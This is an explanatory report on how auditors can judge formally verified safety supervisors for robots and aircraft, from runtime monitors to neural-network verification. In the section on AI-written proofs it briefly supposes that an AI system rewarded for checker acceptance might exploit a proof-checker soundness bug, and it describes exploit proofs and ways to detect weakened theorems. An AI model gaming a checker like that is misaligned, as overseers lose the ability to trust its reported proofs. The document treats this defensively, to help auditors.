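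Model checking examines every state of a system that has a finite number of them. It suits the traffic rules of a robot fleet, such as allowing only one robot at a time in an aisle. Engineers can also use a finite-state model to compute a shield, a component that blocks or replaces any action that could lead to a violation. These methods become difficult to apply as the number of states grows. Two robots on a floor of 100 squares have 10,000 possible arrangements, while ten robots have 100 billion billion. Zheng and colleagues therefore recommend concentrating formal proof on parts and interfaces that are small enough to specify and check, and using a supervisor to enforce the results during operation.

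### Checking the assumptions while the machine runs

The warehouse robot already needs a check that its brakes still deliver 2 m/s². ModelPlex (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) derives such checks from the proof, so engineers do not have to remember every assumption. Its monitor takes two successive sets of measurements and checks whether the model could have led from one to the other. If it could, the proof applies to that step. Otherwise, the monitor triggers the fallback. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study on safety rules for self-driving cars, describes this as finishing the proof at run time.

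For the ground robot, the derived monitor checks that obstacles move no faster than the assumed limit and that each new command is full braking, standing still or an acceleration that the distance rule permits. A similar monitor for the physical motion could check the warehouse robot's brakes. Between two readings 0.05 seconds apart, braking must reduce the speed by at least 0.1 m/s. If the speed drops by only 0.07 m/s, the robot is decelerating at only 1.4 m/s² and the model no longer describes it.

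How much the fallback can achieve depends on what has gone wrong. A supervisor can prevent harm from a bad command by discarding it before it reaches the motors. But in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, Mitsch and Platzer (2018) point out that a physical deviation becomes visible only through its effects, which cannot be undone. The delivery robot's weak brakes show up only once it is braking, and its fallback is to brake with those same brakes, so no check can recover the missing half metre. ModelPlex guarantees a safe fallback only when the real machine deviates from the model by no more than a known amount. For larger deviations, the fallback is a best effort. The manufacturer must therefore build the possible deviation into the stopping distance, or test the brakes before the robot drives near people.

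Slow changes can also escape a check that compares only neighbouring readings. Each comparison has to tolerate the sensor's error, and these tolerances add up. Under Mitsch and Platzer's bound, a sensor error of 0.1 metres at 20 readings a second would allow the true distance to drift 4.2 metres from the model's prediction within one second without an alarm. They address this by carrying forward a running estimate of the true value, which each new reading can narrow. They still assume that the sensor's error never exceeds its specified limit. If a laser scanner misses a person in dark clothing, its readings match those of an empty aisle and the monitor raises no alarm.

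ModelPlex produces formulas that use exact real numbers, which a small processor cannot compute with. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) translates such formulas into machine code with a proof of each step and tests the result on ordinary robot hardware. Most manufacturers write this code by hand, so the auditor must check it for errors separately.

### Comparing ACAS X with a proven rule

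A proof can still be useful when a system is too large to verify directly, as with the aircraft collision avoidance system ACAS X. The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X to tell pilots when to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Its designers modeled an encounter as a series of decisions with uncertain outcomes, and the system takes its advice from a large table. According to *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021), this table divides the possible situations into 29,212,664 regions, so a direct proof would have to cover at least half a trillion cases.

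Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, worked from the physics instead. They surrounded each aircraft with a forbidden zone shaped like a hockey puck and reduced the encounter to a vertical plane. For each piece of advice, they then determined the relative positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows it stays out of that zone. They proved the result in KeYmaera X under stated assumptions, such as how quickly the pilot reacts. The proof does not depend on the table, so anyone can use it to check any version of the table.

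An earlier conference paper, *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), compared the then-current version of ACAS X with the theorem and found counterexamples, situations in which the system's advice conflicted with it. Such a conflict does not necessarily mean a collision, because the simplest version of the theorem accepts advice only if it stays safe without any later correction, whereas the real system can change its advice during an encounter. The team therefore extended the analysis to later advice. For an auditor, each remaining conflict is a specific situation that the manufacturer must explain or fix.

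The 2021 study made the model more realistic by letting the two pilots decide independently. This kind of analysis takes a lot of human work. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) estimates that the KeYmaera X proof took hundreds of hours, and presents a method that automatically generates a usable formula for the safe region. Reusing a proof can also save work. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) starts from a proof of the ACAS X theorem that uses a formula too abstract to compute quickly, and carries the result over to an explicit formula without repeating the whole proof. A robot manufacturer who changes the stopping rule could similarly prove that the new rule never allows anything the old one prohibited.

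### Checking neural certificates during operation

A barrier function for a complicated machine may be too hard to write by hand, so some researchers train a neural network to act as one, often training the controller at the same time. Such a network is called a neural certificate, but it does not prove that the machine is safe until someone has verified that it meets the conditions for a barrier function.

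*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) shows how quickly this verification becomes difficult as the network grows. Its example is one satellite approaching another in orbit. An existing tool verified a network with two layers of eight neurons in 50 seconds, and one with four such layers in about four minutes. It had not reached a result after two hours on a network with eight layers of 16 neurons. It rejected a 16-layer network in six seconds, because a single violation is enough to refute a certificate.

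Their alternative checks only the part of the certificate that matters in the near future. Every tenth of a second, the monitor uses known limits on the satellite's thrust to compute all the states it could reach within a chosen period. If any of these states is unsafe, the monitor checks the certificate along the part of its boundary that the satellite could reach. The networks are linear within small regions, so each check reduces to solving simple inequalities. The monitor took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, and it found violations in the eight-layer network that the conventional tool had failed on.

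The results depend on how far ahead the monitor looks. For the faulty 16-layer network, it raised a warning in 5 of 323 runs when it looked 4 seconds ahead, and in 181 when it looked 20 seconds ahead. A warning means that the certificate fails somewhere the satellite could reach in that time, not that the satellite is about to leave its safe corridor. If every warning triggered the fallback, a supervisor that looked 20 seconds ahead would interrupt more than half of the approaches, which is hard to reconcile with a limit on needless stops.

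An auditor should also ask for the longest computing time, not just the average, because the guarantee requires every check to finish before the next one is due. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that a satellite near the boundary may require many more checks, and that the fallback may come too late as a result. They present the method as a complement to verification before deployment. A manufacturer who submits an unverified neural certificate with such a monitor has shown that the monitor can detect some faults during operation, but has not proved that the machine is safe.

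### Questions for a submitted proof

An auditor with the proof file and the right version of the prover can rerun the proof, but most of the work is identifying the assumptions the proof relies on.

Some of the proof's assumptions are stated at the start, such as "the robot starts at rest", and others are built into the model. In KeYmaera X, a failed test discards the run in which it occurs, and a limit on the motion excludes any motion beyond it. If the model contains the line "at most 0.2 seconds pass between checks", the proof doesn't cover any run in which the processor is late. The auditor should list all such lines and ask what enforces each one in the real robot. The auditor should also ask for evidence that the robot can still do its job. Mitsch and colleagues, for example, also proved that their robot can reach a destination and cross an intersection.

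An auditor needs to know how the manufacturer measured each value and with what margin. The proof needs a limit that the robot never exceeds, so an average is not enough. The table shows how much distance small errors would add for the warehouse robot at full speed.

| Value in the proof | Suitable measurement | Error | Extra distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking of at least 2 m/s² | Weakest of many stops, with full load, worn brakes and the worst permitted floor | 10% weaker | 0.11 m |
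| Delay of at most 0.2 s | Longest time from the obstacle's appearance to braking, with the processor fully loaded | 0.05 s longer | 0.10 m |
| Speed of at most 2 m/s | Comparison of the wheel sensor with an external instrument, with worn wheels | 5% faster than measured | 0.12 m |
| Sensor error of at most 0.1 m | Largest error for dark, shiny and narrow objects | Twice as large | 0.10 m |

Together, these errors would require another 0.45 metres, and the 1.5-metre rule has no margin. Any margin must therefore come from the values used in the proof. For instance, if the machine decelerated at 2.4 m/s² in its weakest measured stop, using 2 m/s² in the proof leaves some room for wear.

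Someone other than the model's author should compare the model with the robot, using recorded test drives with different loads, floors and brake conditions. A proof can be correct without describing the real machine. Platzer gives the example of taking a proof about a bouncing ball, renaming it "car" and running it again. The prover would accept it, but no car would be any safer. A ModelPlex monitor can do much of the comparison by going through the recordings and marking every step that does not fit the model. If the manufacturer cannot account for those steps, the auditor should not accept the proof as evidence about this robot, even if the proof is correct.

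## Proving that the program follows the rule

A proof of the braking rule applies to a formula with exact numbers, but the robot's processor runs machine code that a compiler produced from source code. An error at any step from the formula to the processor can send the robot into a shelf, even if the formula is right. Each step needs its own evidence, because a proof about the source code does not cover the compiler or the processor.

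| Step | What can go wrong | Method | What stays in the trusted base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule to source code | The program miscalculates the stopping distance | Deductive verification (SPARK, Frama-C) | The stated requirement and the prover |
| Source code to machine code | The compiler changes what the program does | Verified compiler (CompCert) or translation validation | The last stages of the build and the processor |
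| Sharing a processor | Other software overwrites the supervisor's memory | Verified kernel (seL4) | The kernel's configuration and the hardware |
| Running on time | A check finishes too late | Worst-case timing analysis | The model of the processor |

### From the rule to the source code

Suppose the supervisor's program works in whole millimetres and stores the square of the speed in 16 bits, which can hold numbers up to 65,535. At full speed the square is 4,000,000. The processor keeps only the last 16 bits, which equal 2,304, so the program calculates a braking distance of less than a millimetre instead of a metre. The supervisor then brakes 0.5 metres from the shelf instead of 1.5, and in the worst case the robot reaches the shelf at full speed just as its brakes take hold.

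A single test at full speed would expose this mistake, but other mistakes show up only for a few unusual inputs. Deductive verification covers every permitted input. The programmer writes a contract for each routine, stating what the routine may assume about its inputs and what it must deliver. A tool turns the program and its contracts into logical formulas, and a solver tries to prove each formula. The robot's contract might require the routine to withdraw permission to drive whenever the distance reading is missing or below the stopping distance. With the 16-bit variable, the proof would fail because the square of the speed doesn't fit at 256 millimetres per second or more.

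SPARK, a restricted version of the programming language Ada, supports this kind of proof, and Frama-C supports it for C programs. With both, the programmer usually has to supply an invariant for each loop. The solver may fail to prove a formula that is true, so a failed proof does not always mean the program is faulty.

Many projects prove only that the program never overflows, divides by zero or reads outside an array, since this takes few contracts. A supervisor with such a proof may still brake too late, so the auditor should compare the contract with the proven rule line by line, including the units, the constants and the direction of rounding. For example, whole-number division drops the remainder, so the program must round the stopping distance up.

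### From source code to machine code

Compilers contain bugs too. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the assembly code it generates behaves as the source program specifies. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a 2011 study that tested CompCert with automatically generated programs and found bugs in its unverified front end, but none in its verified optimisation stages.

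Translation validation checks the compiler's output for each program separately instead of proving the compiler correct. The manufacturer has to repeat the check for every release, but can keep using an existing compiler. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to Copilot, a language that NASA uses to write monitors for experimental drones and rovers. An engineer describes a monitor in Copilot as a set of calculations on streams of sensor readings, and Copilot generates a C program from this description. The paper's tool, CopilotVerifier, proves that the C program does the same as the description.

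One example is a thermostat that averages the last five temperatures, turns the heating on below 18 °C and turns it off above 21 °C. The Copilot description treats the temperatures as an endless sequence, while the C program keeps five of them in a small array and overwrites the oldest. CopilotVerifier first proves that both versions start with the same five values. It then assumes that they agree at an arbitrary moment, gives both the same new reading, and proves that they still agree and call the same alarm functions with the same values. Since the moment was arbitrary, the two versions never diverge. Computer scientists call this relation a bisimulation, and the proof has the same structure as the invariant proof for the braking rule. The thermostat proof has five small goals for the start and 44 for the step, 30 of which are to show that the program stays within its array.

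Scott and colleagues ran the tool on Copilot's own test examples and found several errors in Copilot, including access to memory outside an array and C code that did not match the description. In Copilot, the sign of zero is 0, but the generated C code returned 1. A supervisor that used the sign of the speed to tell whether a robot was moving would have treated a parked robot as driving forwards. Copilot's developers have fixed all these errors. They were already using random testing, but Scott and colleagues think it was unlikely to find some of the memory errors.

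The project took just under a year, and the verifier has fewer than 2,000 lines of code because it builds on existing tools. Verified compilers such as CompCert have usually taken several people several years. For a supervisor written in a small, restricted language, a regulator can therefore ask for this kind of proof without requiring a research programme.

NASA's Langley Research Center has flown drones with monitors that CopilotVerifier had checked. These monitors warned of dangerous mode changes, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal, before they occurred. The equivalence proof was only part of the evidence for those flights. Random tests supported the claim that the monitors would not crash, and random tests and memory measurements together supported the claim that they would stay within their time and memory limits.

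CopilotVerifier also leaves several things in the trusted base, including the Clang compiler. The verifier analyses an intermediate form of the program that Clang produces at its lowest optimisation setting. Clang must still translate that form into machine code, and a manufacturer who ships a more heavily optimised version also relies on Clang to optimise correctly. The auditor should compare the compiler version and settings used in the proof with those used for the product.

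By default, the tool does not analyse floating-point arithmetic, which computers use for fractions. It proves that both versions apply the same operations in the same order, but it does not prove that the rounded results are accurate enough. The robot's supervisor would avoid this problem by calculating in whole millimetres.

The proof also doesn't cover the function that the monitor calls to respond to an alarm. Scott and colleagues assume that this function does not crash or alter the monitor's memory, and leave it to the user to ensure this. In the robot, this function cuts off the motor and applies the brakes, so the manufacturer needs separate evidence for it.

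Even the meaning of a successful proof depends on the settings. In its strict mode, CopilotVerifier rejects a program that could overflow or divide by zero. In another mode, it proves only that the program fails on exactly the inputs for which the description has no valid result. A manufacturer could use this second mode to submit a valid proof for a supervisor that crashes whenever a reading is too large. Engineers can also declare properties of the inputs, such as a maximum value, which the tool assumes without proof.

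### Sharing a processor and running on time

The robot's supervisor has a processor to itself. If the manufacturer moves it onto the planner's computer to save money, the operating system's kernel, which controls access to memory and the processor, must stop the planner from overwriting the supervisor's memory or using up its computing time. seL4 is a small kernel with a machine-checked proof that its C code meets its specification, and translation validation extends that result to the machine code. Further proofs show that programs cannot write to memory without permission.

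An engineer still has to set those permissions. If the engineer gives the planner and the supervisor a shared block of memory for convenience, the proof remains valid but the supervisor is exposed to tampering. The proof also assumes that the hardware works as documented and that no device can write to memory without going through the kernel. An auditor should therefore ask for the product's configuration as well as the kernel's proof.

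A program can be correct and still finish too late. The robot's supervisor must complete a check every 0.05 seconds, and at full speed the robot travels another 0.1 metres with each missed check. Measurements give only the longest time observed, which may not be the longest possible. Worst-case timing analysis works from the machine code. It finds the slowest path through the program and adds up the longest time each instruction on that path could take, allowing for data fetched from slower memory. The analysis needs a limit on how many times each loop can repeat. The C code that Copilot generates has no loops or recursion, which makes the calculation much easier.

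On a chip with several cores, programs on the other cores compete with the supervisor for memory and can delay it by an amount that is hard to limit. This is a good reason to run the supervisor on its own simple processor. A hardware timer adds protection by cutting off the motor whenever the supervisor is late to renew the motor's permission to run. The robot may then stop needlessly, but it will not keep driving on an old reading.

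### The inspection at Darlington

In the late 1980s, Canada's nuclear regulator had to decide whether it could trust software to shut down a reactor. Each reactor at the Darlington power station has two independent shutdown systems. One drops neutron-absorbing rods into the core and the other injects a neutron-absorbing liquid. These were the first shutdown systems in Canada in which software alone determined when to shut down the reactor.

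*An International Survey of Industrial Applications of Formal Methods* (Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston, 1993) reconstructs the dispute from interviews with both sides. The regulator raised no objection in principle in 1982. By 1987 the software was written and tested, but the regulator could not tell from the documents whether the software met its requirements. The regulator's consultant, the computer scientist David Parnas, recommended restructuring and rewriting it. The utility, Ontario Hydro, refused, partly because new code might contain new errors. In May 1989 the two sides agreed on a formal inspection of the existing code instead.

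Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum (2011), in *Software Certification Experience in the Canadian Nuclear Industry*, describe the procedure for each system:

1. Engineers wrote down the required behaviour as mathematical tables that gave the correct output for each range of inputs.
2. A team of analysts worked backwards from the code and produced a similar table for every routine.
3. Another team, independent of the second, compared the tables and investigated every difference.
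4. The company presented the results to the regulator in a walkthrough with an independent moderator.

The teams did nearly all of this by hand. The regulator's reviewer also wrote many of the proofs himself and questioned the company when his results differed. The first system contained only about 2,500 executable lines of code, yet the documents for each system filled 25 thick binders.

Craigen and colleagues put the effort at 35 person-years and the cost at a quarter of the C$16 million spent on the shutdown computers. Kelly, a retired member of the inspection team, gives much higher figures in the talk *Parnas Tables*, first more than $18 million and later more than $30 million. The delay probably cost even more. Craigen and colleagues report that the software held up the licence for at least two to three months, and perhaps up to a year, at C$20 million a month in interest, although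 Parnas pointed out that mechanical problems also delayed the station.

The participants disagreed about what this money had bought. Parnas said the review found a major error that earlier tests and reviews had missed. Kelly saw no increase in safety. Craigen and colleagues conclude that the inspection led to code changes in a few cases where safety was at issue, which is hard to reconcile with Kelly's view. Kelly is more persuasive when he complains that the process did not cover the kernel, the compiler or the timing, so the teams examined one step of the chain in extreme detail and left others unproved.

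The regulator licensed the station for full power in February 1990, but called the software unsuitable in the longer term and told Ontario Hydro to redesign it. The utility could not change the existing software until the redesign. Wassyng and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to starting the verification after the software was finished. For the redesign, engineers wrote precise requirements first, then proved the design against the requirements and the code against the design. They also carried out the proofs for ranges of constants instead of single values, so that a later change within the range needed no new proof. A robot manufacturer could likewise carry out its proofs for a range of braking strengths.

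The regulator chose one slice of the finished software and followed it from requirements to code, without having to repeat all this work. The developers could not know which slice it would choose, so they had to do all of the work properly.

### Proofs as evidence in aviation

Kelly attributes the trouble at Darlington partly to the lack of an agreed, measurable standard for safety-critical software. Aviation now has one for formal proofs. DO-333, a 2011 supplement to the software guideline DO-178C, explains how an applicant can use them in place of some reviews and tests. The notation must have an exact mathematical meaning, and the applicant must justify every assumption and show that the method is sound, meaning that it never reports a false property as proved. Where proofs replace tests, the applicant must find another way to show that the proofs cover every requirement and that the code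 does nothing unintended. Some tests on the real hardware are still required, because a proof about source code cannot detect a badly connected sensor.

As Torens and colleagues explain, DO-178C grades software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level D, where its effects would be minor. Proving a monitor correct helps it meet the level that the unproven function would have needed, but does not lower that level.

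The prover may be faulty. DO-330 sets out how an applicant qualifies a tool, with requirements that depend on the harm a fault in the tool could do. The requirements are strictest for a code generator because it could put an error into the aircraft's software. They are lighter for a prover, which can only miss an existing error, but they become stricter for critical software if the applicant uses the prover's results to justify skipping other checks. The applicant must specify what the tool has to do in the project, test that it does so, and record its version, settings and known faults. Large provers are hard to qualify, but some can output a complete proof for a much smaller program to check step by step, so the applicant needs to qualify only the smaller program.

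Even with these standards, Scott and colleagues know of few successful uses of formal methods in safety-critical practice, and they are still working out how to present their results to auditors. CopilotVerifier can print every goal with a short explanation of what it shows, and engineers can arrange these goals in a diagram under the safety claim they support. An auditor can then trace a claim such as "the alarm sounds exactly when it should" down to individual formulas.

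### Where verified systems still fail

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for bugs in three research systems that keep data consistent across several servers. All three had machine-checked proofs. The team searched for more than eight months and found 16 bugs, but none in the verified protocols, although it looked specifically for protocol errors. Such errors are common in unverified systems, so the proofs evidently worked.

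Eleven of the bugs were in or around the thin layer of code that connects the verified program to the network and the disk. In one system, this layer assumed that a client's request always arrives in one piece, and the server crashed when a request arrived in parts. The corresponding code in the robot reads the distance sensor and operates the relay. The manufacturer should test this code especially hard because the proof assumes that it works correctly.

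Two more bugs were in specifications. Users of one system would expect it to carry out each request exactly once, even if the network delivers a duplicate. The program did this, but its specification did not require it. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the protection by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed the proof. The developers replied that they had known about the gap and did not consider it an error. A regulator and a manufacturer could easily have the same misunderstanding about a supervisor, even if its proof is valid.

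The last three bugs affected the verification tools. One build program reported success whenever the prover crashed, for example by running out of memory, so a crash would have led it to approve a program that contradicted its specification. Three research prototypes are too few to estimate how often such bugs occur in industry. Still, all 16 bugs were outside what the proofs covered, and much of the code responsible was short enough for an auditor to read.

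### Proofs written by AI

AI models are starting to automate the labour that made Darlington so expensive. DafnyBench is a set of 782 programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in prover, from which researchers removed the hints that the prover needs. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that the best success rate at restoring these hints rose from about 68% in the original study to about 89% for the strongest newer model. About 96% of the programs were solved by at least one of the newer models. A harder benchmark, with more than 12,000 problems, requires a complete program and its proof. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), the success rate in the proof language Lean was only 27% when this benchmark appeared.

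AI systems have since completed much larger proofs. According to a presentation by the Lean project (2026), a general-purpose AI converted the widely used compression library zlib to Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. By September 2026, Anthropic's Claude had written a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean.

Nobody could review 13 million lines by hand, so a proof checker tests every step against a fixed set of logical rules. If the checker is sound, it accepts only proofs whose conclusions follow from their assumptions, regardless of who or what wrote them. An auditor therefore does not need to know how the AI found the proof or whether the AI is trustworthy.

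The AI-written zlib also did well in testing. The kirancodes.me post describes a test in which Claude searched the library for weaknesses. All theorems and documentation had been removed so that Claude would not know the code was verified. Over 105 million automated test runs found no memory errors in the library's own code. They did find a memory error in Lean's runtime, which every Lean program relies on, and a crash in a part of the library that nobody had verified.

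The checker cannot determine whether the theorem is the right one to prove. For example, a program that never compressed anything would also satisfy the theorem that decompression returns the original file. *SkillForge* (2026), a system that generates Dafny programs, therefore measures two success rates, one for programs that pass the verifier and one for those that also behave like a reference program. The risk of proving the wrong theorem grows when an AI also writes the specification, as in the workflow of *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026). A person who understands the machine has to read the specification, and a supervisor's specification should be short enough for that.

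Checkers can also be unsound. In July 2026, an AI-assisted project published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. In an account that skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Lean's developers trace the result to a bug in the kernel, the small core that checks proofs. They released a fix within an hour of receiving the bug report. An engineer honestly trying to prove a true statement is unlikely to hit such a bug, but an AI system rewarded whenever the checker accepts its proof might find one, so the auditor has to check AI-written proofs with more than one tool.

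### How an auditor reruns a proof

The auditor should rerun the proof on a clean computer, using the manufacturer's source files and exact tool versions, without any stored results. If a later version of the tool fixes a soundness bug, the auditor should repeat the run with that version. Rerunning the proof does not show whether the robots in the warehouse contain this same program.

Next, the auditor should break the program on purpose, as Fonseca and colleagues recommend. In the robot's supervisor, the auditor could reverse the comparison between measured distance and stopping distance, or delete the check for a missing reading. The proof should fail after each change. If it still succeeds, either the specification does not cover that behaviour or the tool is reporting success without checking anything.

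The auditor must then check what the proof assumes. In Lean, the word "sorry" stands in for a missing proof, and a command lists every axiom on which a theorem depends. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits found a case in which Lean's compiled code gave a different answer from its logical definition, and used the contradiction to "prove" Fermat's theorem in a few lines. Lean marked the proof as correct, but the list of axioms contained an extra entry, which showed that the proof relied on the compiler.

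SPARK and Frama-C let a programmer insert a statement that the prover accepts without proof. SPARK also lets the programmer exclude whole sections of code from the analysis. The auditor should search for every such statement and exclusion, and for every input property declared in CopilotVerifier.

A manufacturer could also weaken the theorem itself, perhaps by changing a definition in another file. Lean's Comparator tool guards against this. According to its page on Lean's package site, it takes a file with the statement to prove, a file with the submitted proof, and a list of permitted axioms. The auditor should write or approve the statement file. Comparator can also run a second, independent kernel called nanoda. The bug behind the Collatz "disproof" got past Comparator's standard check but did not affect nanoda. According to Lean's release notes, however, a single proof could exploit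 different bugs in both kernels, and the researcher who discovered the Collatz bug had demonstrated this.

Something in the robot must enforce each remaining assumption, as with the proof of the braking rule. For example, the proof might assume that the speed reading never exceeds 2,000 millimetres per second. That is reasonable if the input check stops the robot at any higher reading, but the auditor should find that check in the code and test it with a reading of 2,001.

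## Judging a supervisor that depends on machine learning

The warehouse robot must brake at 1.5 metres for a shelf but at 3.4 metres for a person walking towards it, and its supervisor cannot distinguish between them. If the robot braked at 3.4 metres for everything, it could never approach a shelf at full speed. A manufacturer might therefore add a camera and a neural network that recognises people. The robot would then brake at 3.4 metres for a person and at 1.5 metres for anything else, but its supervisor would depend on machine learning.

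### Where the learning sits

What evidence an auditor can realistically demand depends on what the learned part does.

If the supervisor contains no learning, the manufacturer can prove the rule and the program correct and measure the brakes and sensors, however complicated the planner is. The auditor should ask whether such a supervisor would be enough. For example, the robot could treat every obstacle as a person and slow down near shelves. At 0.5 metres per second, it needs only about 1.1 metres to stop safely, even if someone is walking towards it. This slows every delivery but removes the hardest part of the audit.

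With learned perception, a network turns camera images into a statement, such as "person ahead", and an ordinary program applies the braking rule to it. Proofs can still cover the rule and the program, but they assume that the statement is true, and the evidence for that can only be statistical. The design should limit the harm a wrong statement can cause. The robot's distance sensor works without the camera, so if the network misses a person, the robot still brakes at 1.5 metres. The supervisor should also use 3.4 metres by default and switch to 1.5 only when the network reports with high confidence that no person is there. That way, it keeps the longer distance if the image is blank or the network crashes.

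With a learned decision rule, the network determines when to brake. If its inputs are a few measured quantities, such as distance and speed, a tool may be able to prove that it brakes whenever it should. If its inputs are images, nobody can state exactly when it should brake, so an auditor should not accept it as the only supervisor. EU machinery law may also require an outside body to assess a learned safety component.

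### How a tool verifies a neural network

The property to prove is that no input in a given region leads to a forbidden output. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers compare verification tools on such problems. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The tool must either find a counterexample or prove that none exists.

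Suppose a tiny network replaces the robot's braking rule. Its only input, x, is the number of metres by which the obstacle is too close, so x is 0 when the robot can only just stop in time. The network has two neurons, and each replaces a negative result with zero:

A = max(0, x − 0.5)

B = max(0, 0.5 − x)

score = A + B − 0.8

The robot may drive if the score is above zero. The manufacturer wants to prove that the score is never above zero when x is between 0 and 1.

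Bound propagation sends the whole range through the network at once. For x between 0 and 1, A and B are each at most 0.5, so the score is at most 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.8 = 0.2. This bound is above zero, so it doesn't prove the property. It is also higher than the score can actually get, because A and B cannot both be 0.5 for the same x. Branching splits the range at 0.5 and repeats the calculation for each half. A is always 0 in the lower half and B is always 0 in the upper half, so the score is at most 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3 in both. The property therefore holds for every x between 0 and 1.

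However, at x = 1.4 the score is 0.1, and the robot may drive at full speed 10 centimetres from the shelf. The proof is correct but covers too small a region. A tool given the range from 0 to 1.5 would have found the counterexample. An auditor reading such a proof should check the region first.

The winner of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, works on the same principle with better bounds. It bounds each neuron with straight-line functions of the inputs instead of fixed numbers, adjusts these lines to tighten the result, and splits neurons into cases where the bounds remain inconclusive. Each neuron it splits can double the number of cases, so the running time can grow exponentially.

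### From ACAS Xu to larger networks

ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for drones, became the standard example of network verification. Researchers compressed its huge table of advice into 45 small networks with 300 neurons each. The five inputs are the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading and the two speeds. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) recounts how Katz and colleagues used a logic solver to prove exact safety properties of these networks. One property is that a network never reports "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Engineers could specify this property because every input has a known physical meaning. The proof covers one piece of advice at a time, so showing that the aircraft never collide still requires a proof about their motion.

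Levy and Perl consider exact proof intractable beyond a few thousand neurons. The competition now sets much larger problems:

| Network in the 2026 competition | Parameters | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Neural certificates for control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| Tiny ImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 |
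| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 |

These are the sizes of the problems that were set, and a tool may run out of time on any of them. Difficulty also depends on the size of the input region being checked. For VGGNet16, some properties allow a single pixel to change and others allow all of them to, so a manufacturer who reports verifying a network with 138 million parameters may have verified very little about it.

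Rounding is a problem here too, because many tools reason about exact numbers. Earlier competitions tolerated small violations of the stated limits, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 the organisers required a counterexample's input to lie exactly inside the region, and a counterexample could overrule another tool's proof only if it also met the output condition exactly. An auditor can reduce the problem by requiring a margin, such as a score below −0.01 instead of below zero, and by running two different tools. Agogino and colleagues also ask for evidence on the network after it is converted into the form that runs on the machine, because conversion can change its behaviour.

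### Why a proof cannot show that a camera recognises people

For image networks, the usual property to verify is local robustness, which means that the network's output for one particular picture stays the same as long as no pixel changes by more than a given amount. In the competition's vision transformer problems, each pixel may change by up to 1/255 of the full range, a single brightness step in an ordinary digital image. The two networks in that benchmark classify only about 60% and 62% of the unaltered test pictures correctly, so they would still misclassify about four in ten even if a tool proved robustness around every picture they get right.

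The same gap exists for the robot. A manufacturer could prove robustness around 10,000 photographs of people without learning anything about the next person to enter the aisle. When someone steps to the side, many pixels change by far more than one brightness level.

To prove that a network recognizes people correctly, someone would have to define exactly which of all possible images show a person, and nobody can do that. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that even "the gripper is holding the object" needs another classifier or a hand-made detector before a monitor can check it. A proof that relied on a second classifier would show only that the two networks agree.

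Some researchers put an image generator in front of the network instead. One competition benchmark does this for a taxiing aircraft. The generator's four inputs are the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two numbers that vary the surroundings. A tool can then cover every combination of the four. But the result applies only to images the generator can produce, and the generator is also a trained network. If a generator for the warehouse could not produce a person crouching behind a pallet, the proof would not cover that case.

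### Statistical evidence for learned perception

The simplest alternative is to test the network on a random sample of demands and calculate an upper limit on its miss rate. This limit is valid if the tests are independent and resemble the demands the robot will meet. Ten thousand frames from 100 people are much closer to 100 independent tests than to 10,000, because successive frames show the same person in the same clothes.

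Manufacturers can use such tests more efficiently by proving what they can and testing only the rest. Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025), in *ScenicProver*, do this for a simulated car that brakes automatically for the car ahead. It measures the distance with a radar, a laser and a learned camera system, and uses the middle of the three values. The radar's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's manufacturer does so if there is no rain or snow. When both guarantees apply, the middle value is accurate whatever the camera reports, because it is either one of the two accurate values or lies between them. This case needs no testing, so all the tests can be run on narrow vehicles and bad weather. For the same computing effort, this approach gave a stronger guarantee than testing the whole system at once. The argument depends on the sensor guarantees,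 so an auditor should check these first.

Conformal prediction uses recorded examples to choose a threshold with a known error rate. Suppose the network gives each object a score for how much it looks like a person. The manufacturer records 99 people and notes the lowest score each one receives. The supervisor then treats an object as a person if its score is at least the fifth-lowest of these values. If the next person is no different from the other 99, their lowest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks. Only five of those ranks are below the threshold, so the probability of missing the next person is at most 5%.

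The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that the new case comes from the same source as the recorded ones and that their order does not matter. Recordings made in summer do not meet this assumption for people in winter coats. The guarantee also averages over everyone, so a 5% miss rate could mean that the supervisor misses half of a group that makes up a tenth of the staff, and no one else.

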